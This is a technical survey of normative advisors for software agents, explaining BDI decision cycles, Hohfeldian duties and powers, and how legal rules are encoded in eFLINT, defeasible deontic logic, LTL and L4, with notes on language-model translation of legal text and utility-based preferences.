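# Normative advisors: combining legal rules with an agent's own preferences

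## Agents, legal rules and preferences: the basic concepts

A normative advisor is a software component that tracks what a body of rules requires and reports it to an agent, a program that pursues goals somewhat independently of its user. The agent then makes its own decision. The rules, or norms, come from outside the agent, for example from statutes, contracts or the terms of a trading platform. The agent's own preferences rank its options, either as a plain ordering (the early delivery before the late one) or as numbers (8 for the early delivery, 5 for the late one). The option it ranks highest may be unlawful, and the set of lawful options can change overnight when a legislature or a contracting party amends the rules.

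A small and stable set of rules can be programmed directly into a system. Mohajeri Parizi (2024), in *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures*, a thesis about marketplaces for data, calls such solutions "compliant by design". Hard-coding a policy makes the system the most efficient but also the hardest to maintain. Access-control systems are easier to maintain because they check each request against a policy store that an administrator can edit without changing the rest of the system. The thesis accepts both approaches for simple cases but argues that they soon become inadequate as cases grow more complex. A data marketplace must comply with data-protection law, contracts between particular members and each company's internal policy at the same time. These sources carry different authority, someone has to interpret each of them, and they may conflict. Some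 rules also concern what must happen after an act, and a check at the point of access cannot apply those. People and companies also take part in the marketplace, and programmers cannot make them comply.

### How a BDI agent decides

Much of the work on this problem uses BDI agents, which a programmer writes in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman described human practical reasoning in these terms in the 1980s. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) traces the line from Bratman to the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the earliest implementations. Beliefs are the facts the agent holds true. Desires usually take the form of goals. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to. In most implementations, according to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), the agent chooses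 among predefined plans and does not compute new ones as it runs.

Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a series of steps. Mohajeri Parizi illustrates the decision cycle with a household robot written in ASC2. The thesis introduces this agent language, which closely follows the older AgentSpeak(L) and Jason. The robot believes that there is a French restaurant and that it is at home. The goal of going to a place and ordering a meal triggers one of its plans. The plan's condition is that the place is a restaurant and that the robot is not there yet.

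1. **Event.** The robot receives the goal of going to the French restaurant and ordering vegetable soup, meat and white wine. The goal joins a queue, and a selection function takes it out when its turn comes.
2. **Relevant plans.** The program compares the event with the trigger of every plan in its library and keeps the plans that match. Matching also fills in the blanks: "some place" becomes the French restaurant.
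3. **Applicable plans.** The program tests the condition of each remaining plan against the robot's beliefs. Here the condition holds. Had the robot already been at the restaurant, this plan would have dropped out.
4. **Intention.** If several plans are left, another selection function chooses one, and the robot commits to it. The first step moves the robot to the restaurant. The second step, ordering, is itself a goal, so it goes back through the same process as a new event.

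If no plan remains, the goal fails. This scheme is still in use. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) gives the same sequence in pseudocode, with a first step that discards goals the agent has already achieved. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the vocabulary to agents that run on language models, where an intention is an active plan or a queued tool call.

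Legal rules and preferences fit naturally into two steps of the cycle. The test in the third step can include a legal question, such as whether the robot may enter the restaurant. Preferences guide the choice in the fourth step.

### Rules that regulate and rules that define

A regulative norm obliges, permits or forbids behaviour that could exist without the norm. People talked before there were rules about talking, and Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example that students must not speak during an exam. A tenant's lease shows all three forms: the tenant must pay the rent (obligation), must not sublet (prohibition) and may keep a cat (permission). Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of such concepts, derives the last two from the first. If O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, then

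- *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* holds, that is, when there is an obligation to refrain from *p*;
- *p* is permitted when ¬O¬*p* holds, that is, when there is no such obligation.

Under this definition, a permission is only the absence of a prohibition. Legal texts also grant permissions explicitly, often as exceptions to a general duty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses an obligation to do *p* alongside a permission not to do *p* when *q* holds. If we read the permission as an exception, not doing *p* when *q* holds breaks no rule.

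Constitutive norms, by contrast, have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a bank transfer counts as a payment, and a raised hand counts as a bid at an auction but not in a classroom. In Criado Pacheco's companion example, a situation in which students have to solve exercises privately counts as an exam. A program that registers thirty people writing in silence cannot apply the ban on speaking until it has established that the scene is an exam. Qualification is the step of deciding which legal fact or act an observed event amounts to. The institutional state is the running record of the results, together with the duties and powers that hold at a given moment.

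### Duties, claims, powers and liabilities

The word "obligation" does not specify to whom the obligation is owed. The jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld addressed this by analysing legal rights as relations between two parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* sets out the four resulting pairs of positions, two of which matter here.

The first pair is duty and claim, which are the same relation described from each party's side. If a painter contracts to paint a homeowner's house, the painter has a duty to the homeowner, and the homeowner has a claim against the painter.

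A power is the ability to change legal positions by a deliberate act. Its counterpart is a liability, which here means exposure to such a change, not owing damages. A creditor who forgives a debt exercises a power, and the debtor's duty to pay disappears without any act by the debtor. Powers and liabilities concern who can change claims and duties, which in turn concern what people ought to do. A sale involves both kinds of relation, since a buyer who accepts an offer exercises a power that creates the buyer's duty to pay and the seller's duty to deliver. The norm language eFLINT, which Mohajeri Parizi combines with ASC2, is based on Hohfeld's relations.

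An agent can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, reproduce an example about a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to bring up their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, the marriage is valid, but he faces a reprimand. The same distinction applies to software agents. If a purchasing agent signs without the power to sign for its company, there is no contract. If it has that power but has been instructed not to use it, the contract is binding and the agent has committed a violation. A builder can't distinguish these cases using an access check that returns only "not allowed".

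### Rules that an agent can break

Regimentation means making it impossible for an agent to break a rule. Criado Pacheco describes two ways to do this. The designer can route every message and resource request through a trusted gateway, or can write the rule into the agent's own program. The alternative is enforcement, under which the agent can break the rule and someone detects the breach and responds to it. Andrighetto and colleagues contrast a metro station whose gates open only for a valid ticket with a train that anyone can board and on which an inspector may check tickets. They add that even the gates only make breaches rare, since a determined passenger can force them.

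Much law has to be breakable. A gate can enforce a prohibition by blocking an act, but it cannot enforce an obligation, such as a buyer's duty to pay, because an obligation requires an act. A community can instead attach consequences to paying and to not paying. Andrighetto and colleagues make this argument for both people and autonomous agents, but it is weaker for software, because a designer with access to the code can hard-wire the payment. However, a marketplace has no access to the code of other companies' agents, and even a hard-wired buyer will default when its account is empty.

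Law also contains obligations that arise when someone breaks another obligation, such as the duty to pay compensation for late delivery. These are called contrary-to-duty obligations. A specification that simply excludes late delivery cannot include the duty to compensate for it. Criado Pacheco adds that no platform can control every action in an open system, and that agents sometimes have good, even cooperative, reasons to depart from a norm.

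The case for regimentation is stronger in physical systems. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes placing a simulation of the building between its AI agents and its equipment, so that commands that break a rule never execute. Faulty sensors or poor calibration can make the simulation wrong, and it will then block lawful commands or let unlawful ones through. Ghoroghi treats it as an open research problem which rules to enforce by blocking commands in advance and which by auditing afterwards, and also who should check the simulation itself.

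When an agent can break a rule and take a penalty, the form of the penalty matters. An agent with numerical preferences may subtract the fine from the gain, which makes the fine a price, and the agent breaks the rule whenever the gain is larger. Something similar can happen among people. Andrighetto and colleagues point to evidence that people may break rules more often after a financial penalty is introduced, because the penalty destroys the moral reason to comply.

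A normative multi-agent system is a group of agents governed by explicit norms that they can follow or break. The definition that Mohajeri Parizi adopts from earlier work by Boella and colleagues also requires the system to specify how far the agents can modify the norms. A system whose designer hard-wires every rule falls outside this definition. Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish two readings of it, and the stricter one also excludes systems whose norms exist only in the designer's specification. Under that reading, the norms must be in declarative form within the agents and the system themselves. An advisor needs norms in this form because it has to consult them while the system runs.

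### Adopting a norm

An agent adopts a norm when it takes the norm into its reasoning, whether or not it obeys it. An agent that has adopted a speed limit can work out where the limit applies and recognise that it is driving too fast, but still not slow down. In Mohajeri Parizi's design, an agent adopts a set of norms by starting an advisor loaded with them, and it can drop a set while it runs. The buyer in the thesis's sale example adopts its norms as its first goal, before any offer arrives. Criado Pacheco's agent architecture has separate components for acquiring norms and complying with them. Adoption goes deeper when a person internalises a norm, such as good manners, and treats politeness as a private principle that they keep to without needing sanctions.

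A legal norm binds an agent whether or not the agent adopts it. Andrighetto and colleagues observe that a system may hold an agent accountable for a norm it did not know about. A trading agent that drops the tax code from its advisor still owes the tax. Changes in the law complicate adoption further. Annulment removes a norm as if it had never existed, even for past events, but a norm that a legislature abrogates still governs events from before the abrogation. An agent that deletes the old text on the day of an abrogation therefore can no longer settle last month's transactions correctly.

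### Where the norms sit

The older approach places norms inside the agent's own reasoning. A programmer can store them as beliefs, with extra rules for drawing conclusions from them, and leave the decision cycle unchanged. Alternatively, the programmer can rebuild the cycle so that obligations compete with desires, as in the BOID architecture. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes a current version in which each AI agent on a programming team has a normative reasoner. The reasoner checks whether a goal would involve a prohibited action or prevent the agent from meeting an obligation, and it also screens the language model's output. This approach makes the norms available when the agent chooses what to do, but the agent has to store a rulebook that mostly concerns other people, and it has to be modified whenever the law changes.

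An external advisor keeps the legal rules outside the agent. It maintains the institutional state, answers queries about what the agent may do and notifies the agent of new duties. One agent can use several advisors, such as one for each of two rival interpretations of a statute, and several agents can share one. The agent still decides whether to obey, which events to report to the advisor and in what legal terms to report them. Reporting is the weak point of the arrangement, because if the agent fails to report a delivery, the advisor's record will show a duty that the agent has in fact discharged.

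Norms can also be built into the environment. In the setting of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents compete for rewards under norms such as a ban on toxic posts, and any agent can report another. Under the simplest mechanism, every reported agent is removed and earns nothing from then on. This kind of enforcement does not require access to an agent's internals, which is why open systems depend on it. However, it only catches violations that someone can observe, and where one agent's gain is another's loss, automatic removal gives each agent a motive to report an innocent rival. The paper also explores more robust mechanisms. Its agents are also given the norms in their prompts, so a builder can put norms in both the agent and the environment.

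To build an advisor, someone first has to turn the legal text into a form that a program can evaluate, and also write down the agent's preferences. The builder then has to connect the two by translating events into legal terms and legal duties into goals for the agent. After that, the builder can decide what the agent does when its preferred option is unlawful, a choice with grave consequences if the agent selects military targets under humanitarian law. The rules may also conflict with one another, so the agent needs a way to tell which one prevails. Agents that learn by trial and error have no hand-written plans that a builder could attach rules to, and agents that run on language models often have none either, so both need other methods. Finally, a reviewer has to verify that the encoded rules match the law and that the agent behaves as its builder intended.

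## Writing legal rules in a formal language

A normative advisor can apply only rules that someone has written in a form a program can run. Writing them is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages four to five pages a day and risks burnout at that pace. Part of the effort goes into deciding what the legal text means, which the coder has to do whichever formal language they use.

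### From legal text to code

The work has five steps.

1. Choose the source. One question often depends on several texts. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, examines whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date. The answer takes at least five provisions from a statute, a decree, the decree's annexes and its addenda. An addendum of 2014 let certain firms keep the status until 31 March 2018, and the main text of the statute does not mention this.
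2. Fix an interpretation. On one reading of that addendum, firms that were still too large in April 2018 entered a three-year grace period. On another reading, they lost the status at once. The coder has to choose and record the choice. A deliberately vague term, such as "undue delay" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), can stay open as a fact that someone asserts case by case.
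3. Name the facts, acts and duties. In the Dutch FLINT method, a legal expert fills in a frame for each act, stating who performs it, whom it affects and what it changes, in words from the source.
4. Encode. A programmer turns the frames into code and supplies what the legal text leaves implicit. van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, give the example of a frame in which "valid marriage" is simply true or false. Code generated from it can record only one marriage until the programmer attaches the fact to a couple.
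5. Have a lawyer check the result. Few lawyers read code, so the practical method is to run cases and ask whether the outcomes are right.

Coders who skip the third step produce encodings that share few rules. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. When the encodings were compared by meaning rather than exact wording, the coders agreed on about half of the terms and 3% of the rules. After settling on a common vocabulary, they agreed on 85% of the terms but only 26% to 53% of the rules. The remaining differences came from how each coder understood the law and preferred to encode it.

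### A sale contract in eFLINT

van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *eFLINT*, introduced the language, whose name is short for "executable FLINT". The specification below encodes a minimal sale. One person offers another an item at a price. If the other accepts, the buyer must pay and the seller must deliver.

```
Fact person Identified by Ann, Ben
Fact item   Identified by Bicycle, Lamp
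Fact price  Identified by 100, 200
Placeholder seller For person
Placeholder buyer  For person

Fact offer            Identified by seller * buyer * item * price
Fact payment-overdue  Identified by buyer * seller * item * price
Fact delivery-overdue Identified by seller * buyer * item

Act make-offer
  Actor seller
  Recipient buyer
  Related to item, price
  Creates offer()
  Holds when seller != buyer

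Act accept-offer
  Actor buyer
  Recipient seller
  Related to item, price
  Creates duty-to-pay() When offer(),
          duty-to-deliver() When offer()
  Terminates offer()
  Holds when offer()

Duty duty-to-pay
  Holder buyer
  Claimant seller
  Related to item, price
  Violated when payment-overdue()

Duty duty-to-deliver
  Holder seller
  Claimant buyer
  Related to item
  Violated when delivery-overdue()

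Act pay
  Actor buyer
  Recipient seller
  Related to item, price
  Terminates duty-to-pay(), payment-overdue()
  Holds when duty-to-pay()

Act deliver
  Actor seller
  Recipient buyer
  Related to item
  Terminates duty-to-deliver(), delivery-overdue()
  Holds when duty-to-deliver()
```

The opening lines list the people, items and prices, and define "seller" and "buyer" as names for a person. An `offer` specifies who offers what to whom, and for how much. The remaining clauses work as follows.

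- `Actor` is the party who performs the act, and `Recipient` is the party whose legal position the act can change. In Hohfeld's terms, the actor has a power and the recipient a liability. The current version of eFLINT still accepts `Recipient` but treats it as deprecated, because the effects of an act already show whom it touches.
- `Related to` lists whatever else the act or duty concerns.
- `Creates` makes facts true and `Terminates` makes them false. Accepting an offer creates two duties and uses up the offer.
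- `Holds when` gives the condition under which the act is available. Ben can accept only an offer that exists.
- `Holder` is the party who owes the duty, and `Claimant` is the party to whom it is owed.
- `Violated when` gives the condition that turns an open duty into a breached one.

Empty brackets save repetition. Inside `accept-offer`, the expression `offer()` means the offer with the same seller, buyer, item and price as this acceptance.

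The two `When offer()` guards are needed because of the difference between power and permission. In current eFLINT, an act takes effect even if the actor was not permitted to perform it, as with the priest whose forbidden marriage ceremony is still valid. The guards stop the program from recording debts on both sides if Ben "accepts" an offer that Ann never made. The interpreter still reports a violation, which is harsher than contract law, where such an acceptance is merely ineffective.

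### The contract as a transition system

A transition system is a set of states with labelled steps between them. In eFLINT, a state σ is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and it serves as the institutional state that an advisor maintains. If an act creates the facts *C* and terminates the facts *T*, the next state is

σ′ = (σ ∖ *T*) ∪ *C*.

The interpreter then adds the facts that follow from the `Holds when` clauses, including which acts are now available. The table follows one sale of the bicycle. For brevity, it omits the available acts, further offers and late delivery, and payment can become overdue only once the bicycle has arrived.

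| State | Facts that hold | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | make-offer → 1 |
| 1 | offer | accept-offer → 2 |
| 2 | duty-to-pay, duty-to-deliver | pay → 3; deliver → 4 |
| 3 | duty-to-deliver | deliver → 0 |
| 4 | duty-to-pay | pay → 0; payment becomes overdue → 5 |
| 5 | duty-to-pay (violated), payment-overdue | pay → 0 |

A scenario is a path through these states. In the following script, a plus sign asserts a fact and a question mark asks a question:

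```
make-offer(Ann, Ben, Bicycle, 200).
accept-offer(Ben, Ann, Bicycle, 200).
deliver(Ann, Ben, Bicycle).
+payment-overdue(Ben, Ann, Bicycle, 200).
?Violated(duty-to-pay(Ben, Ann, Bicycle, 200)).
pay(Ben, Ann, Bicycle, 200).
```

The answer is yes. In the 2020 paper, a path is action-compliant if every act was available when someone performed it, and duty-compliant if no duty is violated in any state. This path is action-compliant but not duty-compliant. Ben's late payment returns the contract to state 0, but the recorded path still shows when the breach occurred and who committed it.

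The table also shows a gap that a lawyer should notice when checking it. After a completed sale the contract is in state 0 again, with nothing to show that the bicycle now belongs to Ben, so Ann can offer it a second time. The programmer would have to add a fact for ownership, make offers depend on it and make delivery update it.

eFLINT has no clock, so another program has to report that payment is overdue, for example a timer that the seller starts on acceptance. Qualification can also happen outside the specification, but since 2021 a clause called `Syncs with` has allowed the programmer to write it into the code. In an auction example by van Binsbergen and colleagues, a raised hand triggers the act of placing a bid. A bank transfer could trigger `pay` in the same way.

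### eFLINT in use

The 2026 paper, first posted in November 2025, reviews 11 software systems that use eFLINT. Most are laboratory prototypes, such as a case-management system for civil servants whose buttons and forms change when the encoded policy changes. One system, the Products and Data Exchange, is in operation. This Dutch platform, released in October 2025, checks data transactions against parts of the GDPR and its own governance rules, which together take up 1,543 lines of eFLINT.

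On those rules, a test scenario of 49 statements took 19.5 seconds with the original interpreter and 3.7 seconds with the newest implementation, which uses a logic solver called Clingo. But the newest implementation needs a complete specification and scenario before it can evaluate them, whereas an advisor receives events one at a time. Until its developers add incremental input, anyone building an advisor must either use the slower interpreter or resubmit the full history of events at every step.

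The original interpreter also handled "not" unpredictably. For example, a rule might make a bidder the auctioneer if nobody else is. With three bidders, any one of them could qualify, and users could not predict which one the interpreter would pick. The Clingo version, which is based on a formal semantics from 2025, returns every consistent answer, so users can see that the rule is ambiguous.

van Binsbergen and colleagues are frank about other limits. Legal experts without programming skills cannot use the language, and neither implementation can report the chain of rules that made a fact true. An advisor that tells an agent "you must pay" can therefore give only part of the reason. eFLINT also treats a prohibition as the mere absence of a permission, so a specification cannot contain an explicit permission and an explicit prohibition that clash, nor a priority between them.

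### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic is strongest at handling exceptions and priorities. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues define a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation between rules. The three types of rule can be illustrated by an extension of the bicycle sale in which Ben has signed an order form, the bicycle arrived with a fault, and Ann has since repaired it. O(*x*) means that *x* is obligatory.

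- Facts: *signed*, *defective*, *repaired*.
- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. *r*₀: *signed* → *accepted*. A signed form counts as acceptance.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it. *r*₁: *accepted* ⇒ O(*pay*), and *r*₃: *defective*, *repaired* ⇒ O(*pay*).
- A defeater (⇝) can block the opposite conclusion but never establishes its own. *r*₂: *defective* ⇝ O(¬*pay*). A fault entitles the buyer to withhold payment without obliging him to do so.
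- Superiority: *r*₃ > *r*₂. The repair rule prevails over the rule about faults.

A proof resembles an argument between two parties. To prove that Ben must pay:

1. Find an applicable rule for the conclusion. *Signed* is a fact, so *r*₀ gives *accepted*, and *r*₁ then supports O(*pay*).
2. Collect the rules for the opposite conclusion. The only one is *r*₂.
3. Answer each of them. A rule drops out if one of its conditions fails, but *defective* is a fact, so *r*₂ applies. A stronger applicable rule can still defeat it. Both conditions of *r*₃ are facts, and *r*₃ is superior to *r*₂.
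4. No objection is left, so O(*pay*) follows.

The rule that defeats the objection can be different from the rule that first supported the conclusion. Before the repair, *r*₃ did not apply, so no rule defeated *r*₂ and the proof failed at the third step. Ben then had no duty either to pay or to withhold payment.

The coder can add the exception and the exception to the exception without changing *r*₁. In eFLINT, the coder would have to write the same logic into the duty's conditions by hand. Statutes often consist of a general rule followed by exceptions, so an encoding in defeasible logic can follow the structure of the text more closely.

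### Obligations that arise from a breach

Contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a duty to compensate for late delivery, defeat standard deontic logic, as a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm demonstrates. Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, set out the derivation. Let *p* mean that Ann delivers on time and *q* that she invoices the full price. The contract and the facts are:

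1. O(*p*). Ann must deliver on time.
2. O(*p* ⇒ *q*). It must be the case that if she delivers on time, she invoices the full price.
3. ¬*p* ⇒ O(¬*q*). If she is late, she must not invoice the full price.
4. ¬*p*. She is late.

In this list the arrow ⇒ is the ordinary "if … then" of classical logic. A real contract could easily contain these four sentences. Standard deontic logic, however, has an axiom by which O(*p* ⇒ *q*) implies O(*p*) ⇒ O(*q*). Sentence 2 therefore gives O(*p*) ⇒ O(*q*). Together with sentence 1, this implies O(*q*), meaning that Ann must invoice the full price. Sentences 3 and 4 imply O(¬*q*), meaning that she must not. Another axiom rules out contradictory obligations, so the four sentences are inconsistent. In classical logic anything follows from an inconsistency, so a program that reasoned this way could conclude that Ann has any obligation at all, such as to burn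 the bicycle.

Moving the O in sentence 2 to get *p* ⇒ O(*q*) avoids the contradiction but does not solve the problem. In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its condition is false. Once Ann is late, the sentence therefore follows from her lateness alone and no longer represents a separate term of the contract.

In defeasible deontic logic, the coder writes three defeasible rules and one fact:

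- *c*₁: ⇒ O(*p*), a rule without conditions
- *c*₂: *p* ⇒ O(*q*)
- *c*₃: ¬*p* ⇒ O(¬*q*)
- the fact ¬*p*

Rule *c*₁ gives O(*p*). Rule *c*₂ does not apply, because it needs *p* itself to be true, and a duty to deliver on time does not make the delivery punctual. Rule *c*₃ applies and gives O(¬*q*). As a lawyer would expect, Ann was obliged to deliver on time, did not, and must now reduce the invoice. O(*p*) and ¬*p* are consistent, and together they represent the breach. The false condition of *c*₂ does not make the rule trivially true, because rules here are not material conditionals.

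A coder might still write *c*₂ with O(*p*) as its condition, which would bring the clash back. Rules *c*₂ and *c*₃ would then block each other, and the invoice would remain undecided until someone declared one of them superior. The rest of the contract would be unaffected.

eFLINT avoids the puzzle by a different route, since it has no axiom that derives one duty from another. A programmer can add an act, say `demand-interest`, that holds when `Violated(duty-to-pay())` and creates a duty to pay interest. Compensation then depends on the seller's decision to claim it, which suits a contract that gives her the choice. For automatic interest, the programmer would derive the duty directly from the violation.

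### Deadlines

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states and is widely used to specify how programs should behave over time. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

- X φ: φ is true in the next state.
- F φ: φ is true now or in some later state.
- G φ: φ is true now and in every later state.
- φ U ψ: ψ is true now or in some later state, and φ is true in every state before that.

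The rule that a buyer must pay before the deadline after accepting becomes

G(*accept* → (¬*deadline* U *pay*)).

The formula means that whenever acceptance happens, payment also happens, and the deadline does not pass before it. The sequence *accept*, *deliver*, *pay*, *deadline* satisfies the formula. The sequence *accept*, *deliver*, *deadline*, *pay* does not, because the deadline comes before the payment. If each state stands for one day, a coder can also write a two-day limit directly, as G(*accept* → (*pay* ∨ X *pay* ∨ XX *pay*)).

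LTL has no built-in way to represent a debtor or a creditor, and a sequence either satisfies a formula or fails it. This makes compensation awkward to express. A coder could require the buyer either to pay on time or to pay late with interest, but late payment with interest would then satisfy the formula, and the breach would not be recorded.

The contract language L4 has built-in deadlines and remedies. Watt, Goodenough and Wong, in *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, use it for a loan agreement in which the borrower must repay the first half on the fifth day. A clause marked HENCE names the rule that comes into force if the borrower pays, here the duty to repay the second half. A clause marked LEST names the rule that applies otherwise, here that the lender may send a notice, which gives the borrower a second chance. Each active rule has a timer that counts down by one every day. If the deadline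 passes on an obligation without a LEST clause, the contract ends in a state of breach.

L4 reads almost like a contract, but the 2023 version lacks features that lawyers need. It has no priorities between rules, and it keeps running without a warning when one rule requires an act that another forbids. The encoding of the loan agreement also cannot express that the other clauses should lapse when the borrower's whole debt falls due early.

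### Choosing a language

Two other languages, Symboleo and InstAL, resemble eFLINT in that events start and end facts. Symboleo is designed for contracts. Like eFLINT, it builds on Hohfeld's duties and powers, but it has the stages of a contract's life built in, and its conditions can refer to the whole timeline, not only the present state. InstAL describes institutions using duties and powers, chiefly for multi-agent systems, and translates these descriptions into a logic program that a solver can run.

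The table compares the four languages described in more detail.

| | eFLINT | Defeasible deontic logic | LTL | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Acts create and end duties and other powers | None in the basic logic | None | An act can bring further rules into force |
| Exceptions | Extra conditions, no priorities | Defeaters and superiority | Part of each formula | No priorities |
| Time | Order of events; an outside timer reports deadlines | None in the basic logic; extensions exist | Order of events, or a count of states | Deadlines in days |
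| Reparation | An act or duty that depends on a violation | A rule that depends on the breach | Awkward, since breach and compliance blur | LEST clauses |
| Speed | 3.7 seconds for 49 statements under 1,543 lines of rules | Efficient, but rules may need regenerating | Fast on one log, potentially very slow over all possible runs | No timings in the paper |

The entry on regenerating rules comes from Neufeld and colleagues, whose version of the logic has no variables. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, so a rule about being close to a ghost needs a separate copy for each pair of positions. They found it faster to generate the relevant copies after every move than to load them all in advance. A marketplace with thousands of buyers would face the same problem.

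eFLINT is the natural first choice for an advisor that runs alongside an agent, because it keeps a record of duties and powers and updates it with each event. Defeasible deontic logic suits a statute with many exceptions, and its proofs serve as explanations, which eFLINT cannot yet provide. LTL is most useful to a reviewer who wants to prove that no possible run misses a deadline. L4 fits contracts with staged remedies and fixed time limits. A project can also combine languages. For example, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam translated eFLINT specifications into the input of a model checker so that a reviewer could test their temporal properties. Standard deontic logic remains useful for defining terms, but a rule set that must remain usable after one of its rules is broken needs a different language.

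### Translation by language models

A language model that produces a first draft in seconds is attractive if an expert can encode only a few pages a day. Horner and colleagues tested eight models on 22 passages from the complaint-handling rules of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. The best prompt included three worked examples and told the model to name the basic facts, set out the if-then structure, identify obligations and permissions, and then write the rules in defeasible deontic logic.

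OpenAI's o3 produced 57 rules, compared with 52 in an expert's encoding. Of o3's rules, 44 had a conclusion that matched an expert rule, and 36 of those also had matching conditions. These 36 full matches make up 63% of o3's rules and cover 69% of the expert's. The true error rate is somewhat lower than this suggests, because a rule also counts as a mismatch when the model correctly splits one expert rule into two or encodes a detail that the expert left out. No model in the comparison confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition.

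Cross-references caused more trouble. One passage allows a supplier to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models invented a suitable fact for "has complied with clause (c)", but did not use it when they encoded clause (c), so nothing could make the fact true. Giving a model all the passages at once produced slightly more consistent names but cruder rules, and DeepSeek-R1's output fell from 47 rules to 31. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes a similar experience with the US tax code. Language models quickly produced usable drafts in the logic language Prolog, but the drafts contained many errors and depended strongly on the prompt.

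*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that frontier models fail on chains of exceptions when they apply legal text directly, without a formal encoding. Defeasible logic was designed to handle such chains. In the paper's system, a model writes the rules and a solver evaluates them, so at least the application of the rules is mechanical.

The choice of target language also affects the result. In *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, Sileno and Marino had models translate 48 simple scenarios into two norm languages, ODRL and DCPL, then back into English, and then into code again. With GPT-5 mini, the two versions of the code had an average similarity of 0.60 in DCPL and 0.49 in ODRL, where 1 means identical. Supplying only the language's formal schema made the code most consistent but the English least faithful to the original. The test measures whether meaning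 is preserved across the round trip, so a model that misreads a rule the same way each time would still score well.

Both agreement and disagreement between different models are more informative. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine frontier models to encode ten provisions of EU law as decision trees. A solver then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers, and a model turned selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to judge. Even trees with nearly the same structure gave different answers in many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that categorises people by race for law enforcement, a question that also divides legal commentators. The method cannot determine which answer is right, but it shows the lawyer the cases where an interpretive choice changes the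 outcome. Reviewing those cases is a better use of time than reading code line by line.

Even a careful check can miss a misreading if the checker interprets the rule the same way as the coder. Bae tested encoded rules against 10,901 annual statements in which Korean listed companies disclosed whether they were small or medium enterprises. Bae's own encoding agreed with the disclosures in 83% to 86% of cases, and in 89% to 90% once it included the 2014 addendum. The two readings of the disputed grace period gave different results in 189 cases, and the disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. Companies can misstate their own status, so not every mismatch is an error in the code.

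Four language models also wrote versions of the rule from different selections of the law. For three of them, supplying the right provisions helped less when Bae scored the rules against the disclosures than against the reference encoding. The test's design explains part of that gap, but a project that grades a model only against its own expert's encoding is likely to overrate the model. Few areas of law have independent records on this scale, so most builders will have to compare several encodings and ask a lawyer, preferably not the one who chose the interpretation, to decide the cases where the encodings differ.

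## Writing down what the agent prefers

The law often leaves several options open. An agent buying something may have five lawful offers and no legal reason to choose one over another, so its builder also has to write down what it prefers. Quantitative preferences use numbers, which can express how much better one option is than another. An agent needs this information when it weighs risks. Qualitative preferences put the options in order and are easier for people to state.

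### Preferences as numbers

A utility function U gives each possible outcome a number. If an action *a* can lead to several outcomes *o*, each with probability P(*o* | *a*), its expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

and the agent chooses the action with the highest result. Suppose a buyer values early delivery at 8, late delivery at 5 and no delivery at 0. One supplier delivers early 60% of the time and otherwise not at all, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8. Another always delivers late and scores 5, so the agent chooses the second supplier. A plain ordering (early, then late, then never) could not settle this choice.

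Many tasks involve a series of decisions. The standard model for them is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R(*s*, *a*) is the number the agent receives for taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent looks for a policy, meaning a choice of action for every state, that maximises the expected total

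E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ].

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1 now. Agents trained by reinforcement learning receive their preferences in this form.

The numbers are hard to obtain. If the buyer's value for early delivery were 9, the first supplier would score 5.4 and win, but few buyers could say whether 8 or 9 is right. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, note that many users lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to supply a detailed utility function. The number of outcomes also grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 outcomes. A common shortcut is to score each attribute separately and add up the scores, but this works only if the attributes contribute independently. It cannot represent a diner's preference for white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup,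 because the wine with the higher score would win with both soups.

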